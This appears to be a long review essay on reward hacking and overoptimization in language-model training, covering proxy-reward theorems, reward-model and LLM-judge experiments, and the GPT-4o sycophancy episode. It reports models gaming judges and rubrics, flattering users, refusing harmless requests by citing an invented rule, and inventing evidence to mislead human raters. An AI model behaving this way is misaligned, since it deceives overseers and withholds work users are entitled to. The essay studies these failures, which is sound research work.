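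The paper's numbers are much larger. It suggests that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, a full record of everything it will observe, might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the part in square brackets reaches terabytes only if the baseline has trillions of zeros after its decimal point. The case for a prohibitive requirement therefore depends partly on treating nearly all conceivable records as worthless and on counting each one separately.

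### Whether one judgment informs another

The first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If so, an agent that learns customers hate one false promise learns nothing about a second false promise in slightly different words. People who think language models have learned what we want reject this assumption. They think a model can learn from a modest number of examples that customers don't want to be deceived, then apply this to replies it has never seen.

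The figure of 2.3 million bits depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A proxy can't carry more information about the true reward than the true reward contains, so if a rule of a million bits captured everything the designer wanted, no proxy could need 2.3 million. Under independence no such rule exists, because each outcome's value is a separate fact.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and offer a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same true reward. The agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. If groups are easier to reach than single outcomes, the requirement falls.

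They argue that it probably won't fall by much, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one of its members.

This seems too strict for outcomes that differ only in details outside the agent's control. Suppose a customer reads an honest reply at 9:01 in one outcome and at 9:02 in another, and the two are otherwise identical. They are equally good, and usually at most one of them can happen, but the shop can almost always reach the group that contains both. If a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent can reach the group 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real outcomes are neither all attainable together nor fully independent,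 so the requirement could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

At the minimum of 3.7 bits, this theorem no longer gives a reason to expect disaster, but 3.7 bits may not be enough. The second theorem also leaves out generalization from one group to another, which believers in learned intent consider most important. A lesson about honesty learned from late parcels should carry over to refunds and medical advice, but they also need it to carry over to strange plans that people have never discussed. If the value of such plans is independent of anything a model has learned, the first theorem may describe them fairly well.

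The text that language models learn from in pretraining could easily supply the missing bits. The mathematics doesn't require the designer to have written the message, so everything people have written about what they like, regret and forbid could count toward the total. Suppose a training set contains 10 trillion bits and only one in a million of them carries new information about what people want. That gives 10 million bits, over four times the 2.3 million in the example.

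It is less clear that text contains the right information. People write mostly about outcomes they have experienced or imagined. Under the first theorem's assumption, an agent could learn nothing from judgments about those outcomes about one that nobody had described. Whether the judgments help with new outcomes therefore depends on how well they generalize, and the theorem assumes that they don't. The information must also reach whatever model computes the score.

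### Limited optimization

The paper's third theorem is more encouraging. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy makes an agent more useful than doing nothing, provided the agent doesn't optimize too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

The agent starts with equal probabilities for all the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment. It then multiplies each policy's probability by

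e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number λ measures optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the proxy has no effect, and as λ grows the agent settles on whatever policy the proxy ranks highest.

The proof uses a proxy that adds independent random noise to a small fraction of the true reward. Making the fraction smaller can reduce the proxy's information about the true reward to as few bits as one likes. The noise favors no policy on average, so a small increase in λ shifts probability toward the better policies. Suppose two policies looked equally good beforehand but are worth 0.6 and 0.4. Choosing between them at random gives 0.5 on average. If the proxy rates the better one 0.1 higher, λ = 1 raises its probability to about 52.5% and the average to 0.505.

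The theorem requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a developer's actual reward model may have errors that aren't independent noise. The theorem also doesn't give the maximum gain or the value of λ at which the gain becomes a loss.

Developers can keep optimization pressure low, for example by penalizing KL divergence from a pretrained model or ending training early, but both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the designer keep revising the objective while the agent works. The agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer could respond to what it does. None of the three theorems covers this case, because they all assume the designer fixes the objective at the start.

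## What happens when a reward model is optimized too far

Marklund and colleagues proved that gentle optimization against an imperfect score can help, but their theorem doesn't specify when a developer should stop. Experiments on trained reward models give some idea. In these experiments, researchers optimize a policy increasingly hard against a fixed reward model and check at intervals whether its answers are still improving.

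### Summaries that people judged

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment with human judges, in which researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons, then used reinforcement learning against it with a penalty on KL divergence. Moderate optimization worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

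The researchers also trained policies with weaker and weaker penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues include samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250. One post described a landlord who had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. Its summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "pls halp". Summaries of quite different posts follow the same template, including the misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

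Best-of-n sampling would need about 10^109 candidates to reach a KL divergence of 250. A shop that only picks from a model's own drafts is therefore unlikely ever to send customers text like this. Training can reach that divergence because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

Later versions of the reward model did well on ordinary tests. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched labelers' choices about as often as labelers matched one another's, and it scored a correct summary above one that swapped the people's roles about 97% of the time. But about 42% of the time, it scored a post's title written twice above the title written once. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges chose it about three quarters of the time. A policy under light optimization would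 rarely write a title twice, so an error like that does almost no harm until training starts to reward it.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older score that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. They used each score to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE. The reward models, which had learned from human choices, could therefore be optimized further than a simple formula before quality fell, as believers in learned intent would expect.

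### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold model that had 6 billion parameters. Their proxy models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy, which answered a wide range of written instructions, usually had 1.2 billion. The researchers held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing.

They found that simple formulas described the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling,

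R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later.

The first curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak and four times the KL divergence. The second curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gain of βd. Its gain falls back to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

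We can apply the first formula to the shop with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at a gain of 1.25, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n sampling with n of about 1,400. With n = 60,000, the gain is still 1.16, and the shop would need nearly 200 billion candidates per message to lose the entire gain. Average quality can therefore decline very slowly after the peak under best-of-n sampling.

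Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates before they ran the experiment with 60,000, and it successfully predicted the later results. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start of optimization, because its slope is infinite at the starting point. Both formulas also imply that the gold reward keeps falling forever, an extrapolation that no experiment has tested.

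The results are smooth on average but not for individual questions. The table shows what a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates | Highest-scoring answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
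| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer among its first ten candidates and then replaced it with answers that the proxy scored higher. The last row also gives a reason to be cautious about the gold standard, which scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

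### Why the fall matters

Suppose a reward model's errors were independent of answer quality. Good and bad answers would be equally likely to have any given error, and between two answers with the same error, the better one would score higher. Better answers would therefore be at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. Searching for high-scoring answers might bring little or no improvement, but the selected answers would be no worse on average than the policy's ordinary ones.

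Gold reward keeps rising with the score when such errors and the true values both follow bell curves, so a fall in gold reward rules that case out. Independent errors with heavy tails could bring gold reward back down to its starting level, but no lower. The fridge summary was plainly worse than the ordinary summaries the policy started with, so that reward model must have given high scores partly for things that made the summaries bad.

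Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause. In other experiments, they have seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would prefer short ones.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the gain at the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. No proxy in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters, and the trend gives some reason to expect that a much larger one could be optimized far more before the gold reward started to fall.

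More data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, each increase in data raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline. Using four times as much data brought a large improvement, but going through the same data four times brought none.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a more capable policy does not automatically exploit a reward model's errors faster. But they tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

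The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, had no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the policy trained with the penalty got a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward only by making training settle at a lower divergence. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

If that finding holds, the protection comes from stopping at the right point, so a developer has to know where that point is. A developer could pay people to judge samples from the first part of a run, use their judgments to estimate α and β in the formulas, and predict the peak before reaching it. When Gao and colleagues fitted the curves to the early part of their data, the extrapolations worked reasonably well, but their gold reward came from a model that could score any number of answers at almost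 no cost.

The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more data. They found weak support for this in best-of-1,000 sampling. So within one family of proxies that learned from the same source, those that do better on ordinary comparisons do seem to withstand more optimization before failing. But a developer can't necessarily tell from an ordinary test score how much optimization is safe, because every one of these proxies reached a point after which further optimization made results worse.

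### The same curve without a reward model

A separate scorer is usually smaller than the policy or trained on less, so one might blame it for the whole problem. Some newer methods do without one. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength c, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/c). Solving for the reward gives

reward = c × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt.

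The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. Developers can adjust the policy until these implied rewards fit the labelers' choices, without training a reward model. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the same Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven strengths of penalty. Their gold standard for quality was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

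The reinforcement learning formula and a best-of-n curve both fitted these results surprisingly well, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline, which again suggests that capacity and a careful method help.

Training here does not search for the highest score, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the labelers' choices cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and that training fixes only the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. A policy that writes each of them 49% of the time fits these choices, but so does a policy that writes each of them 1% of the time and a third answer, which nobody has judged, 98% of the time. The researchers trained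 small networks on an artificial task with a single preference and found that they put substantial probability on sequences that were not in the data.

Results from these policies also weaken the hopeful reading of Gao and colleagues' result on accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often each policy's implied reward agreed with labelers' choices. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, picking the one with the most accurate implied reward would have been more or less the same as picking at random.

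### Several scorers, or one that keeps learning

If one reward model makes mistakes, a developer can train several and accept an answer only when all of them score it highly. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one reply in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. All five then overrate the same reply only once in 10^15 replies. But if all five learned from the shop's ratings to give high scores to promises of delivery tomorrow, they overrate the same replies, and using five gives no more protection than using one.

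*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of reward model ensembles. Coste and colleagues reduced reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' setup by using the lowest score in an ensemble or by penalizing disagreement between the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited features that all the reward models wrongly rewarded.

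Ono and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across that average, and gives the answer less weight in training if a small change would be enough. In most of their settings, this gave better results than the alternatives they tried, including an ensemble. However, it doesn't protect against large scoring errors, so a false promise that scores far above the other replies would probably keep most of its influence.

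Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, and the gains add up, the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term moves the peak to k times the distance and makes the gain there k times as large, so four rounds of fresh labels would allow four times the gain. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the possible gain would then be unlimited. The prediction also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up, neither of which the paper tests. There is still reason to expect some benefit, because in each round people judge the answers that the policy has recently learned to give, where the old reward model was most likely to be wrong.

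Fresh labels cost money, so researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list surface features that policies learn to exploit, such as length, formatting and emojis. They feed the policy's internal activity into the reward model and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. With this method, the share of summaries that beat the comparison was 6.3% higher than with the baselines. The retraining uses the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest as examples of good and bad answers. This can keep the reward model up to date with changes in the policy's writing, but if an answer containing a false promise already has the top score, each update will tend to push that score higher. Only a person or some other outside check can reverse such a mistake.

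### What more data buys

Developers can also collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much this helps, using far larger and newer models than Gao and colleagues had. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best stopping point by trying best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts.

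They began with a theory. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. Then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second quantity in the brackets comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. If answers are independent, the comparisons provide no information about any others. The developer can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The first quantity limits how much any policy can gain without moving more than K nats. The smaller quantity sets the limit, so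 the data can't support any further gain from searching past the point where K equals log(pM).

In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), as predicted. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise, and about 95% when noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a log M curve fitted equally well, but for the two larger ones, √(log M) fitted significantly better on noiseless labels.

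This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raised √(log M) by about 1.02. Raising it by the same amount again would take 1.2 billion comparisons. If the gain instead follows log M, matching it would take another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons.

The theory also indicates how much further a developer could search with more data. In best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates at which K reaches log(pM) is proportional to M. The scheme that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable supports a number of candidates proportional only to the square root of M. By these figures, a developer with enough data for best-of-1,000 sampling would need between a thousand and a million times as much for best-of-a-million sampling.

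People who believe that models learn intent reject the theory's independence assumption, as they do the same assumption in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem. The experiment doesn't make this assumption, since the proxies had to apply what they had learned to new prompts. They did so, and the returns still diminished about as quickly as the theory predicts. That counts against the hope that good generalization lets a modest amount of data achieve a lot, at least for scorers of this size.

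A developer worried about edge cases also needs more than a better average. Suppose the shop collects 300,000 comparisons between randomly chosen replies, and one reply in 10,000 contains a false promise. Only about 60 comparisons will involve one. Labelers who can't look up where the parcel is will probably choose the false promise in most of them, so more data of the same kind would teach the reward model to reward false promises more reliably. A few hundred comparisons aimed at delivery promises, made by people who can see the tracking records, would help much more. Aouad and colleagues' law doesn't cover such targeted collection, which they leave to future work along with tests on human judges and on trained policies.

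### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users after OpenAI added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. OpenAI later wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good before the release and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the evaluations used in that decision measured sycophancy.

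Early stopping could not have prevented this on the evidence OpenAI was using, because the measurements it would have used to decide when to stop were favorable. User approval in a short trial is also a proxy, and it shared the weakness of the thumbs-up signal because people tend to enjoy flattery. The testers' unease was closer to a gold standard, but it was an impression that conflicted with favorable numbers.

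The episode is weaker evidence than the experiments about the cause, because OpenAI published no curve of gold reward against optimization pressure and had changed several things at once. Nobody outside the company can say whether a good signal was optimized too far or a poor one was given too much weight. But the episode is stronger evidence in that it involved real users and one of the most widely used models in the world. GPT-4o surely knew that a good adviser doesn't praise every plan, but that knowledge didn't stop training from rewarding the opposite.

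### How bad the damage is

These reward models were built on language models that could already read and write well, and they did well on ordinary comparisons. They still failed once a policy had been optimized hard enough against them, and the amount of optimization needed in the laboratory was well within an ordinary developer's reach. The claim that a scorer stays accurate on whatever a search selects is therefore false for reward models like these.

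It is less clear how far this supports the older worry about extreme outcomes. Optimization mostly produced summaries that were too long or garbled and answers that missed the point of a riddle. A reader would notice most of these failures at once. Even a Reddit summary with the lowest possible gold reward would only be useless. The policies wrote short texts and took no actions, so they could not have caused anything like a flooded workplace.

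When the gold standard is another model, the measurements can overstate or understate the damage. Some of the measured damage may be a disagreement between the two models over answers that people would find equally good. But a proxy trained on the gold model's choices also learns its mistakes. If both overrate confident lies, the gold reward will keep rising as the policy learns to tell them. Gao and colleagues name a related problem as the main limitation of their work: human labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and an experiment that treats the labels as correct can't detect this.

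The gibberish about the fridge may therefore be a less worrying failure, because the labelers noticed it and rated it down. If the policy had learned to convince them that bad output was good, their ratings would have kept rising.

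## Optimizing against judges that understand the instructions

The reward models in those experiments had fewer than 7 billion parameters and could not take written instructions about what the labelers wanted. People who trust a capable model's grasp of intent can fairly call this a weak test. Barnett proposed using a strong language model as the judge. Such a model can identify a false delivery promise as a lie, and a developer can instruct it to give lies lower scores, so it should be harder to fool.

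During 2026, several groups tested this idea. They trained or searched against AI judges and then checked the results by a stronger standard.

### How instructions become a score

The developer converts an AI judge's verdict into a number and uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, just as they would use a trained reward model's score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that training then optimizes the policy for another model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots.

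The instructions can be general or specific. A constitution is a list of principles for all requests, such as preferring the more honest of two answers. In Anthropic's original constitutional AI method, an AI model used such principles to compare pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained an ordinary reward model on its choices. This reward model, rather than the model that could read the principles, scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

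A rubric is a checklist, often written for a single request. The judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items.

Suppose the shop's rubric gives one point for an apology, two for saying where the parcel is, two for saying when it will arrive and one for offering a refund. An otherwise complete reply that honestly admits nobody knows when the parcel will arrive scores 4 out of 6. The same reply with a false promise of delivery tomorrow scores 6. The judge may recognize the lie, but the rubric has no item for honesty. The shop can fix this by adding a line to the rubric, whereas fixing a trained reward model would require new comparisons.

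*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical weakness in each of four ways a judge can score answers. Marks on a scale bunch together as the policy improves, checklists often give too little signal, deductions for flaws can be too harsh, and the result of a comparison depends on the other answer.

### Problems with known answers

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts on school mathematics problems because the answers are known. The judge sees a problem and a proposed solution but not the reference answer, which the researchers use to check the solution's final number.

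Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer such problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A control run that rewarded correct answers showed no such inflation.

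Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of them, up from 57% before training. When Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, they still accepted 65% on average, up from 44%. Using their agreement as the training reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three.

Zhou also derives a limit on the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then

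gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so an accurate policy leaves it little room to do so. When the model could reason at length and answered about 84% of problems correctly, the gap was only 9 percentage points. This limit depends on a, the accuracy of the answers after optimization, which barely changed in Zhou's training runs. A shop whose replies are nearly all honest before optimization may still be unsafe, because if a long search finds a false promise for every customer, none of the replies it sends will be honest.

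Searching without training had a similar effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 tasks and then act as judge to choose among them. Going from one candidate to 16 widened the gap from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared judges of different sizes. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The policy's initial accuracy was 33%.

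| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The largest judge held up best, but by the end it accepted about three times as many wrong answers as at the start. These answers looked plausible. In one that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right until the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

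Rewarding correct answers didn't clearly help this policy either, so its lack of progress can't be due to the judge alone. A policy three times as large gained about five percentage points from that reward, but had no detectable gain with any of the judges.

Factors other than the judge's size also mattered. Against the smaller policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

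### What a rubric leaves out

Answers to medical and scientific questions can rarely be checked against a single number. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on such questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against a rubric for each question. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers on the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

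Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share all three panel models rejected. Under the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

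Most of the errors were ordinary grading mistakes. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of an item, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that missed the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same for both, and training didn't change it much.

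Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that accurate grading can't fix. They compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

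The panel models could judge which answer was better overall, but under the rubric they judged a list of separate items instead. A developer could remove the rubric and reward the overall verdict, but training would then also favor answers that the panel mistakenly judges to be better.

Two other projects modify the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs their defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. It also tracks the reward under the full rubric, because slower training alone could look like a reduction in reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can identify when a policy begins to exploit one.

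Prompts can also exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge favored certain terms, so the system made the model pad every explanation with them. The judge had matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

### Judges that reason before they score

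If hasty grading causes these errors, letting the judge reason before grading should help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores.

Every policy trained against a judge that gave its score immediately eventually got worse by the gold standard, while most were getting top scores from the judge they had trained with. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the decline started later and gold-standard scores peaked higher. Rubrics written by the gold-standard model made the 14-billion-parameter judge agree with that model more often but didn't prevent the decline.

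Other judges learned from the gold-standard model's reasoning and wrote out their own before judging. Policies trained against these judges kept improving by the gold standard, and improved much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Judges that reasoned for longer also produced better policies by the same standard.

The researchers then read the outputs and found that one policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse harmless requests by citing an invented rule and then to vouch for its own answer. It did this in all 100 outputs they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B gave such outputs high marks even after the researchers added instructions aimed at this pattern. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. On the benchmark's creative writing part, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

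This is a clear case of edge instantiation. The judges' instructions stressed helpfulness, accuracy and following the request precisely, yet a refusal to write a requested essay could score near the top. The policy had trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, but what it learned also fooled a judge about 30 times that size.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict the results of training against them. The 14-billion-parameter judge that marked answers without reasoning agreed slightly better with the gold standard than the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, but training against them produced very different results. The episode also weakens any finding that uses other AI models as the standard, including that of Mahmoud and colleagues, because the models may share a weakness. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem.

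### Does the gap shrink as judges improve?

Better judges mostly help. In Wang's experiment, the larger judge in each family was fooled to a lesser degree. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, exploitation did not grow with the stronger judge. Answers optimized against that judge still lost overall quality when the panel judged without rubrics, but the loss in medicine was less than half as large as with the weaker judge, and the loss in science was about a fifth as large.

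Policies improve as well as judges, so it matters whether a judge only needs to be accurate or needs to be more capable than the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with the less capable Flash Lite as judge. The policy's accuracy peaked at 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. An even weaker judge failed sooner, but it was both less accurate and further behind the policy, so this result doesn't tell us which matters.

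Wang tried to separate the effect of a judge's own quality from the effect of its advantage over the policy. One policy faced a judge about six times its size, and a larger policy faced a better judge about five times its size. The first policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner, even though that judge had the greater size advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker medical judge at nearly the same rate. These results suggest that a judge's own quality matters more, which is encouraging because a good judge might then stay reliable as policies improve. However, Wang had only 12 pairings of policy and judge and couldn't separate the two effects statistically. Nearly all of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the policy.

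Changing how the judge works can help more than making it larger. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly. In the programming test, it made the weakest judge worse. In the shop, a judge could catch a false promise by looking up the parcel before reading the reply, but it couldn't check an attempt to console a customer this way, because there is no single correct way to do that.

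Kenton and colleagues instead trained the policy to act as a critic that argues against each solution, and the judge read both sides. Peak accuracy rose from 73% to 75%, compared with 77% for training on correct answers, and it lasted through many more steps of training. In early trials, however, the critic also exploited the judge, which favored length, by writing longer and longer objections, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words.

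A developer can also revise the judge's instructions during training. In EvoRS, an AI agent examines the policy's recent answers every five steps, diagnoses problems with the reward and proposes changes to the criteria or the scoring. It tests each change on the same answers and keeps the current version if no change helps. Li and colleagues report less reward hacking than with fixed rubrics in creative writing and roleplay, and better final quality according to three AI judges. But the agent can only repair failures it notices, and Liu and colleagues found that strong models sometimes reward an obvious failure.

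The trend therefore supports trusting capable judges, but it doesn't show that the problem disappears. If a judge makes errors less often, the shop can search more candidates at the same risk, but if it lengthens its searches to match, its risk is no lower than before.

### People as judges

Models can exploit human approval in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained the first against reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

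People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and could run the programs. After the model was trained, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With a reward model built from general user preferences, the share of wrong answers about passages that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

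The first model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage this. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and would surely have caught more errors with more time. Still, developers who rely on quick human ratings work under similar limits.

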